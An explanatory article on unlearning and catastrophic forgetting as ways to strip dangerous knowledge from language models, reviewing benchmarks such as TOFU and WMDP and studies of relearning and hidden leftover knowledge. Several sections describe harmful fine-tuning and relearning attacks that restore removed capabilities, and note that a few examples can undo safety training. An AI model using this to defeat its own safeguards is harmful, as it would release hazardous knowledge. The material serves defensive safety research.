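# Using forgetting, collapse and interference to remove dangerous capabilities from AI models

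## What forgetting, collapse and interference are, and why they might be useful

Catastrophic forgetting, interference and collapse are ways a neural network can lose abilities. Most engineers work to prevent them, but a smaller group of AI safety researchers tries to cause them. Some want a model to lose knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon or attack a computer network. Others want a model that stops working when someone retrains it for harm.

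### How new training damages old skills

A neural network is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers, which are its weights (or parameters). A large language model, the kind of network behind a chatbot, has billions of them. Training needs a loss, a number that is high when the network does badly on its examples. For a language model, the loss is high when the model gave a low probability to the word that actually came next. The gradient of the loss shows how the loss would change if each weight moved a little. One step of training then moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss:

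$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta - \eta \nabla L(\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for all the weights, $L$ for the loss and $\eta$ for the size of the step. Training repeats this step many thousands of times. Pretraining is the long first round, on huge amounts of text. Fine-tuning is a later, much shorter round on narrower data.

Nothing in this rule protects older skills. Suppose a network has learned task A and now trains only on task B. To a first approximation, one step on B changes the loss on A by

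$$\Delta L_A \approx -\eta \, \nabla L_A \cdot \nabla L_B$$

If the two gradients point in similar directions, the step also helps A, but if they point in opposing directions, it raises the loss on A. This damage to one skill from updates made for another is called interference, and it happens because both skills use the same weights or internal representations (the patterns of activity that an input produces inside the network). If the training data has no examples of A, no updates counteract the damage, and it can build up into catastrophic forgetting, a sharp loss of earlier skills.

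The psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen showed the effect in a 1989 experiment, which French (1999) recounts in *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks*. They trained a small network on the 17 single-digit sums that involve a one, such as 1+1 and 9+1, until it got all of them right. Then they trained it on the 17 sums that involve a two. Its score on the old sums fell to 20% within five rounds of the new training, to 1% after ten, and to zero after 15. People who learn one list of word pairs and then a conflicting list also forget, but gradually. Ratcliff (1990), in *Connectionist models of recognition memory*, found the same rapid loss in networks that had to recognise items studied earlier, and none of the changes he made to the networks eliminated it.

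French traces the problem to the way these networks spread each thing they learn over many shared weights. This sharing makes them useful because it lets them generalise to new cases, but it also means that a new lesson can overwrite an old one. He pictures learning as movement through a space with one dimension for each weight. The network first settles at a point that works for the old examples. New training then moves it to a point that works for the new examples but may be useless for the old ones.

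His review also contains two warnings for anyone hoping to use forgetting as a tool. Networks that seemed to have forgotten everything could often relearn the old material very quickly, although later work found cases where the forgetting was more complete. And when researchers first pretrained a network on a random sample from a well-structured domain, later learning no longer caused catastrophic interference. Language models get something like this broad pretraining, which may be one reason they forget less easily than the tiny networks of 1989.

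### Two meanings of "collapse"

Model collapse happens when a generative model trains repeatedly on its own output and its answers become less varied. In functional collapse, a model loses its general abilities and produces nonsense whatever the input. In papers on removing knowledge, "collapse" usually means functional collapse. The subtitle of *Negative Preference Optimization* (2024), for example, uses "catastrophic collapse" for the outcome to avoid.

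Functional collapse can leave most of a model's dangerous knowledge in place. In a preprint of *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) applied an older method, LLMU, to Zephyr-7B, a chat model with 7 billion parameters. The model's score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, fell from 7.33 to 1.00, the lowest possible score. Yet its accuracy on a set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology fell only from 65.5% to 59.5%, while guessing would give 25%.

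### What unlearning is for

Unlearning means removing chosen knowledge or skills from a trained model without retraining it from scratch. The idea became popular as a way to comply with privacy law, which lets people ask a company to delete their data. A model may already have memorised that data, and training a new large model for each request costs too much.

Removing dangerous knowledge from a model could reduce misuse. Developers mostly rely on training models to refuse harmful requests, and attackers get around refusals with specially worded prompts (jailbreaks). A model that lacks the knowledge cannot reveal it even when a jailbreak works. *Position: Capability Control Should be a Separate Goal From Alignment* (2026) describes three layers of control: choosing the training data, changing the model's weights or representations, and adding guardrails that check the finished system's inputs,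 outputs and actions. Unlearning belongs to the second layer. The paper recommends combining all three because each can fail in different ways.

Filters can't protect an open-weight model, because the developer has published its parameters and anyone can run it on their own machines without them. Users can also carry out harmful fine-tuning, which is further training on harmful examples to undo the model's safeguards. Any remaining protection has to be in the weights themselves. Its tamper resistance is the amount of retraining needed to break it.

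Li and colleagues argued for unlearning in closed models, where the company applies it before serving the model to the public. The company can then keep an unrestricted version for approved users such as virologists and security professionals. This setting is easier because outsiders never have the weights. Open-weight models need unlearning more, but there it has to withstand much stronger attacks.

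In both settings, a model may still rebuild a dangerous capability by combining harmless knowledge that it kept (Barez, Fu and colleagues, 2025, *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*). Removing that knowledge too would hurt legitimate users, especially in cybersecurity, where defenders need much of the same knowledge as attackers.

### Forget sets, retain sets and the two main benchmarks

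Most methods start from two collections of text. The forget set holds examples of what the model should lose, and the retain set holds examples of what it should keep. As Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) describe in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, the usual approach is to minimise a weighted sum of two losses:

$$J(\theta) = \lambda_f L_f(\theta) + \lambda_r L_r(\theta)$$

The term $L_f$ falls as the model gets worse on the forget set, by whatever measure the method uses, and $L_r$ falls as the model gets better on the retain set. The two weights $\lambda$ balance these terms. If the forgetting term is too strong, the model may collapse, and if it's too weak, the model keeps the knowledge.

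TOFU, the Task of Fictitious Unlearning, is a benchmark in which both sets are exact. Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 to invent 200 authors and write 20 question-answer pairs about each. Researchers fine-tune a model on all 200, then try to make it forget 2, 10 or 20 of them. Since the authors don't exist, the model can't have learned about them anywhere else. This also means it takes little compute to build a filtered model, a comparison model trained from the start without the unwanted data (some papers call it the oracle).

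The measure of forgetting in TOFU, "forget quality", depends on that comparison. For each question $q$ about a forgotten author, the benchmark computes a truth ratio:

$$R = \frac{\text{average over wrong answers } \hat{a} \text{ of } P(\hat{a}\mid q)^{1/|\hat{a}|}}{P(\tilde{a}\mid q)^{1/|\tilde{a}|}}$$

Here $\tilde{a}$ is a paraphrase of the correct answer, and the exponents adjust for answer length. A model that retains the facts gives the correct answer a higher probability than the wrong ones, so $R$ is low. A statistical test then compares the ratios from the unlearned model with those from the filtered model. A separate score, model utility, covers the remaining invented authors, real authors and general facts about the world, so it can detect damage to knowledge that is less and less related to the target.

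None of the four methods Maini and colleagues tried did well. A method that seems to forget thoroughly can still fail when compared with a filtered model. In *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (2024), when the forget set was larger, the older methods matched the true answers far less than the filtered model did, because most of their responses were nonsense. TOFU has since become the de facto testbed for unlearning in language models, according to *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025). The control is limited, though, because facts about invented people, learned in one short round of fine-tuning, may be stored in a network quite differently from biology learned over the whole of pretraining.

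WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, is a benchmark that measures dangerous knowledge indirectly. The published version has 3,668 multiple-choice questions. *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026), which still uses the benchmark, counts about 1,270 in biology, 1,990 in cybersecurity and 408 in chemistry. Experts wrote questions about knowledge that leads up to, is closely related to or is a component of dangerous knowledge, so that publishing them would give little help to an attacker. Each question has four options, so a model that knows nothing should score about 25%. Researchers usually also test general knowledge with MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam.

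The WMDP questions are for testing only. For the forget set, Li and colleagues collected biology papers and security-related text from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. They wanted methods that remove a whole field of knowledge using only a limited sample of it. To check whether the public biology questions track more dangerous knowledge, they tested two models on 122 biology questions they had held back as too sensitive to publish. The models scored about the same on both sets, before and after unlearning. This is decent evidence that the public questions do track it, though it comes from two models and one method.

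They also caution that a high score doesn't show that a model is dangerous, because the model may be unable to put the facts together into a plan. They argue that a low score probably means the model lacks the knowledge. A low score is weaker evidence of this once someone has trained the model specifically to do badly on the subject.

### Casper's proposal: make forgetting useful

The AI safety researcher Stephen Casper brought several of these ideas together in a research agenda, *Deep Forgetting & Unlearning for Safely-Scoped LLMs* (2023). He argued that a model for high-stakes use should know only what it needs for its job. One advantage is that this might prevent failures nobody has thought of, since developers don't have to predict how an ability could cause trouble if the model lacks it.

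Casper calls this "scoping" and distinguishes two forms. Passive scoping keeps only what the task requires, like a whitelist. Developers could train on carefully chosen data from the start, let everything else fade during later training, or compress the network so that only the wanted skills remain. Active scoping works like a blacklist, removing specific things the developer has named, such as knowledge useful for bioterrorism. Passive scoping doesn't require a list of dangers, but it can make a model much less useful in general. Active scoping reduces general usefulness less but covers only the dangers on the list.

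Casper links scoping directly to catastrophic forgetting. Researchers in continual learning, which studies how networks can learn one task after another, have spent years finding ways to prevent forgetting. For scoping, he wrote, "forgetting can be a feature and not a bug", and some of their methods might work in reverse, to cause forgetting.

Casper doubted that ordinary fine-tuning would achieve either passive or active scoping. Fine-tuning corrects a model's outputs, so it puts little direct pressure on what the model knows. Large pretrained models also keep old abilities when they train on something else, which makes passive scoping harder. Studies of their internals suggested that fine-tuning adds something like a thin wrapper around mechanisms built during pretraining. Active scoping by fine-tuning had a poor record too. One early attempt tried to remove knowledge of Harry Potter from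 a language model, but Maini and colleagues note that other researchers later found some of it remained. Casper also pointed to work in which as few as ten training examples undid a model's safety training. Much of this evidence concerns refusals and other surface behaviour, so it is good reason to doubt fine-tuning but doesn't rule out every method that uses it.

### Three tests, and the difference between suppression and removal

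Casper listed many properties that a good method should have. Barez and colleagues list five dimensions of evaluation, and Xu and colleagues list six. For a single model, most of these come down to three tests:

1. **Wanted skills survive.** The model still does well on general knowledge, conversation and, hardest of all, harmless subjects close to the forbidden one.
2. **The unwanted skill no longer shows.** This has to hold when someone rephrases the question, asks in another language or tries a jailbreak.
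3. **The skill does not return cheaply.** In a relearning test, evaluators briefly fine-tune the unlearned model and see how fast the capability comes back. Papers often call this a relearning attack.

A filtered model is the natural comparison for the third test. It could also learn the dangerous material, given enough data and time. If the unlearned model learns it much faster, something left in its weights probably helped.

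Suppression only stops a capability from showing, while removal leaves nothing from which it can be quickly recovered. A model that only refuses to answer is a clear case of suppression, and it can easily pass the first two tests. Researchers also look for leftover knowledge with a probe, a small classifier trained on the model's internal states to see what information they hold. If a probe can pick out the right answers when the model can't, the knowledge is still there in some form.

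The word "unlearning" is used for both outcomes. In *Position: The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs*, Yoon, Jun and No (2026) argue that it should be reserved for one guarantee, defined for a training set $D$ and a precisely specified forget set $F$ within it. Exact unlearning produces a model from the same probability distribution as training from scratch on $D$ without $F$ (a distribution, because training involves chance). Approximate unlearning gets within a stated distance of that distribution. They would use other names for lowering the probability of certain answers, scrambling internal representations, overwriting facts, teaching refusals and filtering outputs, though all of these may be worth doing.

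They mainly object that many papers count a wrong or missing answer as forgetting, which rewards a model for not answering. A filtered model, which never saw the data, might still get part of an answer right from context, so a model that always refuses can score better than the filtered model it should resemble. A model can also fail on the deleted data but keep what it learned from it. For example, if a company must delete a set of mathematical solutions from a model, the model may fail on those exact problems but keep the general mathematical skill it gained from them. On this view, WMDP measures only the suppression of a capability, while TOFU's original design tests for unlearning, although some later papers that use TOFU leave out the filtered model.

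Barez and colleagues use the word more broadly, for the "deliberate suppression or removal" of knowledge or behaviour, and there is some reason to do so in safety work. Nobody can list every document that taught a model to be useful to an attacker. Matching a model trained on filtered data may also not be enough, if that model could work out the dangerous answer from harmless facts. The strict definition therefore fits privacy requests better than weapons knowledge. Under either definition, Yoon and colleagues are right that a lower WMDP score alone doesn't show whether knowledge was removed or suppressed.

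## Letting unwanted skills fade through further training

The simplest way to use forgetting is to keep training a model on wanted data and let its other skills decay. This is called retain-only fine-tuning because it uses only the retain set, not the forget set. Developers don't have to collect dangerous text, and a model trained only on wanted data is unlikely to collapse. However, the training doesn't target the unwanted skill. It interferes with that skill only if the gradients for the wanted data and the unwanted skill oppose each other. If they are close to perpendicular, the skill stays roughly as it was.

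### Why training on wanted data may change nothing

Ding, Sharma and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Fine-tuning in Approximate Unlearning*, worked out an extreme case. Their model is a linear regression with more weights than training examples, so it can fit every example exactly. Call the original weights $w_o$, the retained inputs $X_r$ and their correct outputs $y_r$. Fine-tuning ends at the nearest weights that fit the retained data:

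$$w_t = \arg\min_w \|w - w_o\|_2 \quad \text{such that} \quad X_r^\top w = y_r$$

But the original weights $w_o$ already fit the retained data, because they fit all the data. The nearest solution is therefore $w_o$, so the model forgets nothing and its loss on the forget set stays at zero. A filtered model would normally have a positive loss there. Ding and colleagues proved that the fine-tuned model's loss stays at zero even when the retained and forget sets share features.

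Language models are a less extreme case, because their loss on ordinary text never reaches zero and further training always moves the weights somewhat. Many training recipes also use weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step and which this analysis leaves out. Still, Ding and colleagues saw something similar in a real image classifier. They tried to make a network forget one of the ten classes in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photos, and measured "unlearning accuracy", roughly the percentage of images it was meant to forget that it gets wrong. Retraining from scratch scored 100 and fine-tuning scored 8.36. Fine-tuning did much better when they first set some weights to zero, using a map of which weights mattered for the retained data.

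*Forgetting Has Neighbors* (2026) analyses a method that trains a model on random labels for the forget set, then fine-tunes it on the retain set. In a linear model, fine-tuning can bring the answers on retained data back into line with a retrained model's. But it doesn't remove the directions in weight space that belong to the deleted examples, so answers to similar questions outside the retained data can still differ.

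### Retraining only the last layers

Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Adversarial Evaluations for Inexact Machine Unlearning*, had more success with a version called CF-k, in which the network "catastrophically forgets" in its last k layers. CF-k freezes the earlier layers and continues training the last k on the retain set, using the original training procedure. The early layers mostly hold general features useful for any image, while the later ones hold more that is specific to the training data. Freezing the early layers also saves time, because they take the most computation. A stricter version, EU-k (for "exact unlearning"), resets the last k layers and retrains them from scratch.

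In one test, Goel and colleagues removed a whole class from a small set of photos with five classes. The original network recognised 98.0% of the training images from that class. It recognised 15.6% after CF-10, 2.0% after EU-10 and none after full retraining. CF-10 took 5.2 seconds and full retraining took 12.3 seconds.

This is far more forgetting than Ding and colleagues saw, which may be because CF-k involved more training. CF-k ran for half as many passes through the data as the original training, while the fine-tuning Ding and colleagues tested took only about 3% as long as retraining.

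A second test was harder. Before training a 110-layer network, Goel and colleagues swapped the labels on some photos of cats and dogs, and in another dataset on some photos of maple and oak trees. CF-k then had to remove the influence of the mislabelled photos. The table shows how many of those photos each network still assigned to the wrong class of the pair:

| Network | Cats and dogs (of 4,000) | Maples and oaks (of 400) |
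|---|---|---|
| Original | 3,016 | 395 |
| CF-10 | 1,226 | 325 |
| CF-50 | 569 | 86 |
| Retrained from scratch | 390 | 64 |

Even the retrained network makes some mistakes, because some cats look like dogs. Training the last 50 layers removed about 93% of the confusion above that baseline in both datasets. Training just the last ten removed 68% of it for the animals but only 21% for the trees, so traces of the unwanted data evidently extended well below the final layers. The unwanted data was easier to remove from networks whose original training had included standard measures against memorisation, such as stopping early.

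This test suits CF-k, though, because the retain set still held many correctly labelled cats and dogs. These directly contradict the mislabelled ones, so training on them interferes with what the network learned from the wrong labels. Harmless biology text doesn't contradict dangerous biology in this way. Goel and colleagues also judged forgetting only from the networks' outputs, not from relearning time, which they thought couldn't be compared fairly between training procedures. They present CF-k as a simple baseline for other methods to beat.

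### A model with one parameter

*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) uses a simple model to show how later training affects what a model learned earlier. The model has a single parameter $\theta$, which is also its prediction for every input. Its loss on an example with label $y$ is $\frac{1}{2}(\theta - y)^2$, and training starts from $\theta = 0$. One harmful example has a label $Y$ that is either +1 or −1, with equal probability. All the other examples are safe and have the label 0.

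Each training step subtracts $\eta(\theta - y)$ from the parameter. The harmful example therefore moves it from 0 to $\eta Y$, and each safe example after that multiplies it by $1 - \eta$. After $m$ later safe steps, the parameter is $cY$, where

$$c = \eta(1-\eta)^m$$

The loss on the harmful example is then $L_0 = \frac{1}{2}(1-c)^2$. Now suppose someone fine-tunes the model on the harmful example with step size $\gamma$. Each step multiplies the loss by $(1-\gamma)^2$, so the number of steps needed to reach a target loss $\epsilon$ is

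$$\tau = \left\lceil \frac{\ln(L_0/\epsilon)}{-2\ln(1-\gamma)} \right\rceil$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. With $\eta = \gamma = 0.1$ and a target loss of 0.01, the results are:

| Training history | $c$ | Starting loss | Steps to recover | Does $\theta$ reveal the label? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful example came last | 0.100 | 0.405 | 18 | Yes |
| 20 safe steps came after it | 0.012 | 0.488 | 19 | Yes |
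| Model never saw it | 0 | 0.500 | 19 | No |

After 20 safe steps, the model behaves almost as if it had never seen the harmful example, and relearning the example takes just as long as learning it for the first time. But the sign of $\theta$ still gives the harmful label exactly, because the later training shrank the trace of the example without removing any information. A relearning test would not distinguish this model from one trained on filtered data, but inspecting the parameter would.

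Fading also helps little here, because it adds only one step for an attacker. This model learns little from a single harmful example in the first place, and a model that never saw the example can learn it almost as fast. Further safe steps can only push $c$ closer to zero, so fading can at best make relearning as slow as it is for the filtered model.

In this toy model, every safe step directly opposes the harmful one because they share the only parameter. Rosati and colleagues give an approximation for larger networks. If early training shifts the weights by a small amount, each later step $k$ multiplies what is left of that shift by about $I - \eta_k H_k$. Here $I$ is the identity matrix, $\eta_k$ is the step size, and $H_k$ is a Hessian, a matrix that describes how sharply the loss at step $k$ curves in each direction. Later steps shrink the shift in directions where the loss on later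 data curves upward and leave it unchanged where that loss is flat. This fits the result from linear regression, in which training on retained data didn't change the weights in directions the data didn't use.

### Training order in a small language model

Rosati and colleagues then tried the idea on Pythia-160M, a language model with 160 million parameters. They trained it on ordinary web text with a block of training on a target task, and varied when the block came while keeping the total amount of each kind of training the same. Afterwards they fine-tuned the model on the target task and counted the steps it took to reach a set loss.

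In one target task, the model sorted news articles into four topics. Training on this task took place in a 2,000-step block within 10,500 steps of web text. The researchers tested the block at 31 positions, then at 16 more near the end, with five runs at each. Relearning tended to be faster the later the block came, and relearning time dropped sharply near the end of the stream. This suggests that much of the fading happened soon after training moved on to other text. The other task was to write short texts from structured data, with a block of 16,000 steps and 5,500 steps of web text. The effect was weaker, with a small dip in relearning time when the block came after 3,750 steps of web text.

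So order matters in a real language model, at least a small one with harmless target tasks. But the experiment only compares positions with one another, so it doesn't show how close a model that saw the task early comes to one that never saw it. Rosati and colleagues also didn't measure how much information remained in the weights. Their main argument, that even a complete absence of information doesn't guarantee slow relearning, rests on other results.

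### Which examples fade first

An earlier study, *Learning and Forgetting Unsafe Examples in Large Language Models* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2023), found that language models forget some examples much faster than others. The researchers considered a case where a customer fine-tunes a safe model on data that includes unsafe examples, and someone then trains the model on safe data again. They tested three sizes of GPT-2, from 334 million to 1.5 billion parameters, and LLaMA-7B.

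Zhao and colleagues first trained each model on 5,000 examples, by default half of them unsafe. Depending on the experiment, the unsafe examples were stereotyped answers, toxic text or harmful advice. The rest were safe examples of the same kind and ordinary tasks such as answering questions. They then trained the model on only safe examples, up to 7,000. To track forgetting, they measured how many words the model's output shared with the text it had learned. The forgetting rate is the fall in this overlap since the safety training began.

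LLaMA-7B forgot unsafe examples far more than safe ones or ordinary tasks, for all three kinds of unsafe data. When the researchers compared model sizes on the stereotyped answers, the smallest GPT-2 forgot everything at about the same rate. Larger models forgot more of the unsafe examples but about as much of everything else. The same pattern appeared when only the top block of each model was trainable, so the number of adjustable weights can't be the whole explanation. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the pattern arises because larger models represent meaning better, and unsafe examples are opposite in meaning to the safe ones, while ordinary tasks are mostly unrelated to them.

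A control experiment indicates that the safe data has to contradict the particular kind of unsafe behaviour being removed. After 1,000 steps of training on non-toxic text, the forgetting rate for toxic examples was around 60%. When the safe data was stereotype-free answers instead, the rate was only about 19%, close to the 20.6% for unrelated tasks. This makes passive forgetting much less appealing, because developers would again need to know in advance what they want the model to lose.

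The safety training also damaged useful skills. It cut LLaMA-7B's bias score from 0.57 to 0.01, but the model's score on question answering fell from 82.4 to 75.7. Zhao and colleagues therefore used forgetting to detect unsafe data instead. Their method, ForgetFilter, works in four steps:

1. Fine-tune a copy of the safe model on the mixed data.
2. Train that copy on safe examples, for 1,000 steps by default.
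3. Discard every mixed example with a forgetting rate above 0.1.
4. Return to the original safe model and fine-tune it on what is left.

When half the data was unsafe, the filter's F1 score (which combines the share of unsafe examples it catches with the share of flagged examples that are unsafe) was 90.6% for bias, 84.7% for toxicity and 72.2% for harmful advice. The final model had a bias score of 0.08 and scored 83.1 on question answering. Safety training left slightly less bias, but it also reduced useful skill, which filtering did not. The filter can only find the kinds of unsafe data that its safe examples cover.

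Zhao and colleagues also alternated the two kinds of training over many rounds. The bias came back as soon as the model was trained on the unsafe examples again, and in the long run it grew worse. The safety training had suppressed the behaviour without removing it. They suggested that selective forgetting might one day remove hazardous knowledge, such as how to make biological or chemical weapons, but they didn't test this. The models had just learned the unsafe examples in a short round of fine-tuning, and the largest model was small even by 2023 standards.

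### How much large models forget

Later measurements of forgetting in general, made on larger models, suggest that ordinary further training erases little. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after further training, in almost 30 combinations of model and training method. It used 12 public benchmarks and tracked each question separately, because a model that forgets one fact and learns another keeps the same average score.

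Their basic measure, $F$, is the share of questions that a model got right before the training and wrong after it. Some of the early right answers were lucky guesses, so they subtract the number of such changes that chance would produce:

$$F_{\text{true}} = \max\left(F - \frac{1-a_{\text{pre}}}{k-1}\,(1-a_{\text{post}}),\; 0\right)$$

Here $a_{\text{pre}}$ and $a_{\text{post}}$ are the model's accuracy before and after, and $k$ is the number of answer options. The fraction estimates how many questions the model first got right by guessing.

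The closest case to passive forgetting is further pretraining of a general model on a single field. Qwen2.5-Coder and Qwen2.5-Math were trained this way on very large collections of code and mathematics. Forgetting was low to moderate and spread across subjects, although the mathematics models forgot more. Larger models forgot slightly less. Training models to follow instructions also caused low to moderate forgetting, mostly in culture and general knowledge. Short rounds of training in step-by-step reasoning caused very little, but one family of models forgot a lot after training on a large amount of narrow coding data.

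The models probably still had some of the knowledge they seemed to have forgotten. When Harmon and colleagues read individual answers, they found coding models that put the answer inside Python code, or gave a number where the test required a letter. They warn that their measure can count knowledge as lost when the test only failed to draw it out.

Earlier studies often reported more forgetting. Harmon and colleagues cite one that found a drop of about 10% on MMLU, with worse forgetting in larger models. They attribute the difference to training methods, because academic experiments typically train on one task after another and developers train differently. But developers usually want to keep old skills and choose their data accordingly, so the low figures are weak evidence of how much a developer could make a model forget by trying.

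Zhao and colleagues' finding that larger models forget unsafe examples more doesn't necessarily conflict with this trend, because the two studies measured different things. Zhao and colleagues chose safe data that contradicted the unsafe examples, while most of the knowledge in Harmon's benchmarks has nothing to do with the new training. Large models may be good at changing what the new data contradict and leaving the rest alone. If so, they would tend to keep dangerous knowledge, because most of the data developers want to train on don't contradict it.

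The type of training may also affect how much a model forgets. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) compared supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates given answers, with reinforcement learning, in which it produces its own answers and training rewards the correct ones. Supervised fine-tuning caused more forgetting across the tasks and models tested. Harmon and colleagues saw similar forgetting from both, but their evidence is weaker because they compared finished models that differed in many other ways. If the *Retaining by Doing* result holds up, supervised fine-tuning would be the better choice for developers who want skills to fade, and the heavy use of reinforcement learning in current models would make unwanted skills more likely to persist.

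Several researchers have concluded that it is better to keep unwanted knowledge out of a model from the start. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) describes removing a capability that already exists in a base model as "extremely hard". O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, also filter such knowledge out of the data before pretraining, so that the model does not learn it. Filtering does not help with models that have already been trained.

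Training a specialised model on only its own narrow data is also impractical. *Exclusive Unlearning* (2026) tests a method for making a model forget everything outside one chosen field. When the researchers trained a network on the wanted data from random weights, it failed to learn basic language and scored close to zero. They had to start from a pretrained model, with all its unwanted knowledge, and make it forget. The resulting model did not stay safe under even mild further training. After fine-tuning on 400 ordinary instruction examples, about 40% of attacks succeeded. The paper concludes that the method suppressed the harmful capabilities but did not fully erase them from the weights.

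## Why forgotten knowledge often stays in the network

A network can stop giving correct answers while its weights still hold most of the information needed to produce them. Studies of small networks in the 1980s and 1990s found several signs of this hidden knowledge, and recent experiments on language models have begun to show what hides it.

### Savings and spontaneous recovery in small networks

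Psychologists use "savings" to mean the effort a person saves when relearning something forgotten, compared with learning something new. Hetherington and Seidenberg (1989), in *Is There "Catastrophic Interference" in Connectionist Networks?*, looked for savings in McCloskey and Cohen's arithmetic network. They trained it for 40 rounds on sums involving a one, then for 40 rounds on sums involving a two, after which it got only 12.5% of the sums involving a one right. They then retrained it on those sums, mixed with new sums involving a three. A fresh network learned both sets equally fast, so any advantage for the sums involving a one had to come from the earlier training.

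Over the first 25 rounds, the network made significantly fewer errors on the ones than on the threes, but the advantage took a while to appear. The score on the ones rose to 86.3% after three rounds and 97.5% after five, and the network did about as well on the threes during those rounds. A fast rise in the score is therefore not enough to show savings, which is why relearning tests on unlearned models need a filtered model for comparison.

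Hetherington and Seidenberg also tried gradually replacing old sums with new ones. The network still got 91% of the old sums right 35 rounds after it last practised them. This suggests that a few examples of an unwanted skill in later training data could do a lot to preserve it when developers are trying to remove it.

Retraining a network on part of what it has forgotten can also restore the rest. Hinton and Plaut (1987), in *Using Fast Weights to Deblur Old Memories*, taught a network 100 random pairs of inputs and outputs, then damaged its performance on them by teaching it five more. When they retrained it on 50 of the original pairs, its performance on the other 50 at first improved almost as much. The same happened even when they retrained it on only ten.

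This happens because the pairs share weights. The five new pairs pushed the weights away from values that worked for all 100, and retraining on any of the old pairs pushes them part of the way back. For a simple network without a hidden layer, and inputs made of random zeros and ones, Hinton and Plaut calculated that a small step of retraining on one pair helps any other pair a quarter as much, on average. If someone retrains $m$ pairs, the initial improvement on an untrained pair, relative to a retrained one, is therefore

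$$\frac{0.25\,m}{1 + 0.25\,(m-1)}$$

This gives 0.94 for 50 retrained pairs and 0.77 for ten. The benefit shrinks as retraining continues.

Even unrelated training can sometimes help a network recover forgotten knowledge. In *Unicycling Helps Your French*, Harvey and Stone (1996) used a network of the same size and the same kind of task. They taught it 100 pairs, damaged its performance by teaching it five new ones, and then trained it on another five unrelated to either set. After one round of training on the last five, performance on the original 100 had improved in 63.4% of 380 runs. The share fell below half after the fifth round. When Harvey and Stone damaged the network with random noise instead, 65.3% of runs improved after one round, and the share stayed above half for all 50 rounds. These figures don't measure how much performance improved.

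In their geometric explanation, the original weights are the centre of a ball, and the weights after forgetting are a random point on its surface. Training on an unrelated task moves the weights towards some distant point. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a straight path from the surface to that point almost always cuts through the ball, which brings the weights closer to the centre for a while. Real training doesn't follow straight lines, which probably explains why the measured effect was weaker.

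These effects depend on how the forgetting happened. James Stone and Peter Jupp proved in *Free-Lunch Learning* that relearning some associations tends to restore others, and that this becomes more likely as the number of weights grows. Their proof assumes that the weights drifted in random directions. In *Falling towards Forgetfulness* (2008), they later analysed a linear network that forgets because all its weights shrink towards zero. If the weights shrink to a fraction $r$ of their old values, relearning half of the associations makes the others worse on average, by an amount proportional to $(1-r)^2$.

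But shrinking the weights doesn't remove anything from this network either, because dividing every weight by $r$ would restore every association exactly. So even if relearning some items fails to restore the others, the others may still be in the network.

### Spurious forgetting in language models

Language models show the same gap between performance and knowledge. In *When Forgetting Is Not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) cite a 2024 paper by Suhas Kotha, Jacob Springer and Aditi Raghunathan as evidence that a different prompt can restore capabilities a model seemed to have lost. Changing the prompt doesn't change the weights, so any capability it restores must still have been in the network.

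Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) named the problem in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*. In spurious forgetting, a model keeps its knowledge but loses what they call task alignment, the ability to apply that knowledge to a particular task. To test this, they pretrained a model on 100,000 biographies of invented people, each with six attributes, such as a birthday and a university, and taught it to answer questions about those people. Then they trained it on questions about 20,000 new people.

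Accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within the first 150 steps of the new task. To find out whether the model still held the facts, Zheng and colleagues took copies from different points in training, briefly retrained each one on questions about half of the original people, and tested it on the other half. The retraining could not teach the model the test answers because they were about different people. After retraining, a copy taken 150 steps into the new task scored nearly 100%, and one taken at the end scored 96%.

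This is strong evidence that the facts survived. A second experiment, on refusals, is harder to interpret. A chat model with 7 billion parameters refused every harmful request in a test set, then none after brief fine-tuning on ten examples. Training on ten refusals brought its refusal rate back to about 99%. The researchers took this as recovery of the earlier safety training. But refusing is a simple behaviour, and a model that never had safety training might also learn it from ten examples.

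In the biography model, the first 150 steps changed the weights in nearly the same directions as the earlier question-answering training, evidently undoing it. Later steps moved the lower layers' weights in quite different directions. When Zheng and colleagues froze these layers, final accuracy on the old questions rose from 11% to 44%, and the model still learned the new task almost perfectly. Mixing in 20% of the old data instead raised accuracy to 77%.

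The result from freezing raises doubt about using CF-k on language models, because CF-k freezes the early layers in order to forget. If language models depend on their early layers in this way, freezing them could protect the skill a developer wants to remove. The two results don't directly conflict, because Goel and colleagues tested CF-k on image classifiers.

*Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) found a similar pattern with an artificial grammar, in which the researchers knew every rule that generated the training text. Fine-tuning quickly stopped the model from using rules the researchers had deleted. The model's internal representations and its ability to use the deleted rules when they appeared in context deteriorated only after much longer training.

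### Facts that disappear and come back

Palit and colleagues found a case where a model recovered old facts without being retrained on them. They trained a small Transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, on biographies of 4,000 invented people. For each attribute, such as birthplace, they randomly split the possible answers into two halves, using one half for the 2,000 people in set A and the other for the 2,000 in set B. Once the model recalled every fact, they fine-tuned it only on 500 new people.

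When the new people's answers came from both halves, recall of the old facts declined slowly and steadily. When the answers came only from B's half, recall of A collapsed, partly recovered and then slowly declined. (This is a collapse in recall of one set of facts, not the functional collapse of a whole model.) In a model with the usual Transformer layers, recall of A fell to 53% by step 30, recovered to 93% and eventually declined to 75%. Recall of B barely changed during the collapse.

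Recall of A fell further, to 12%, in a simplified model with only attention layers, the parts that move information between words. Yet for 86% of the facts in A, the model still ranked the right answer above every other answer from A's half. It could still tell most of the old facts apart, but it now usually ranked answers from the other half above the right ones.

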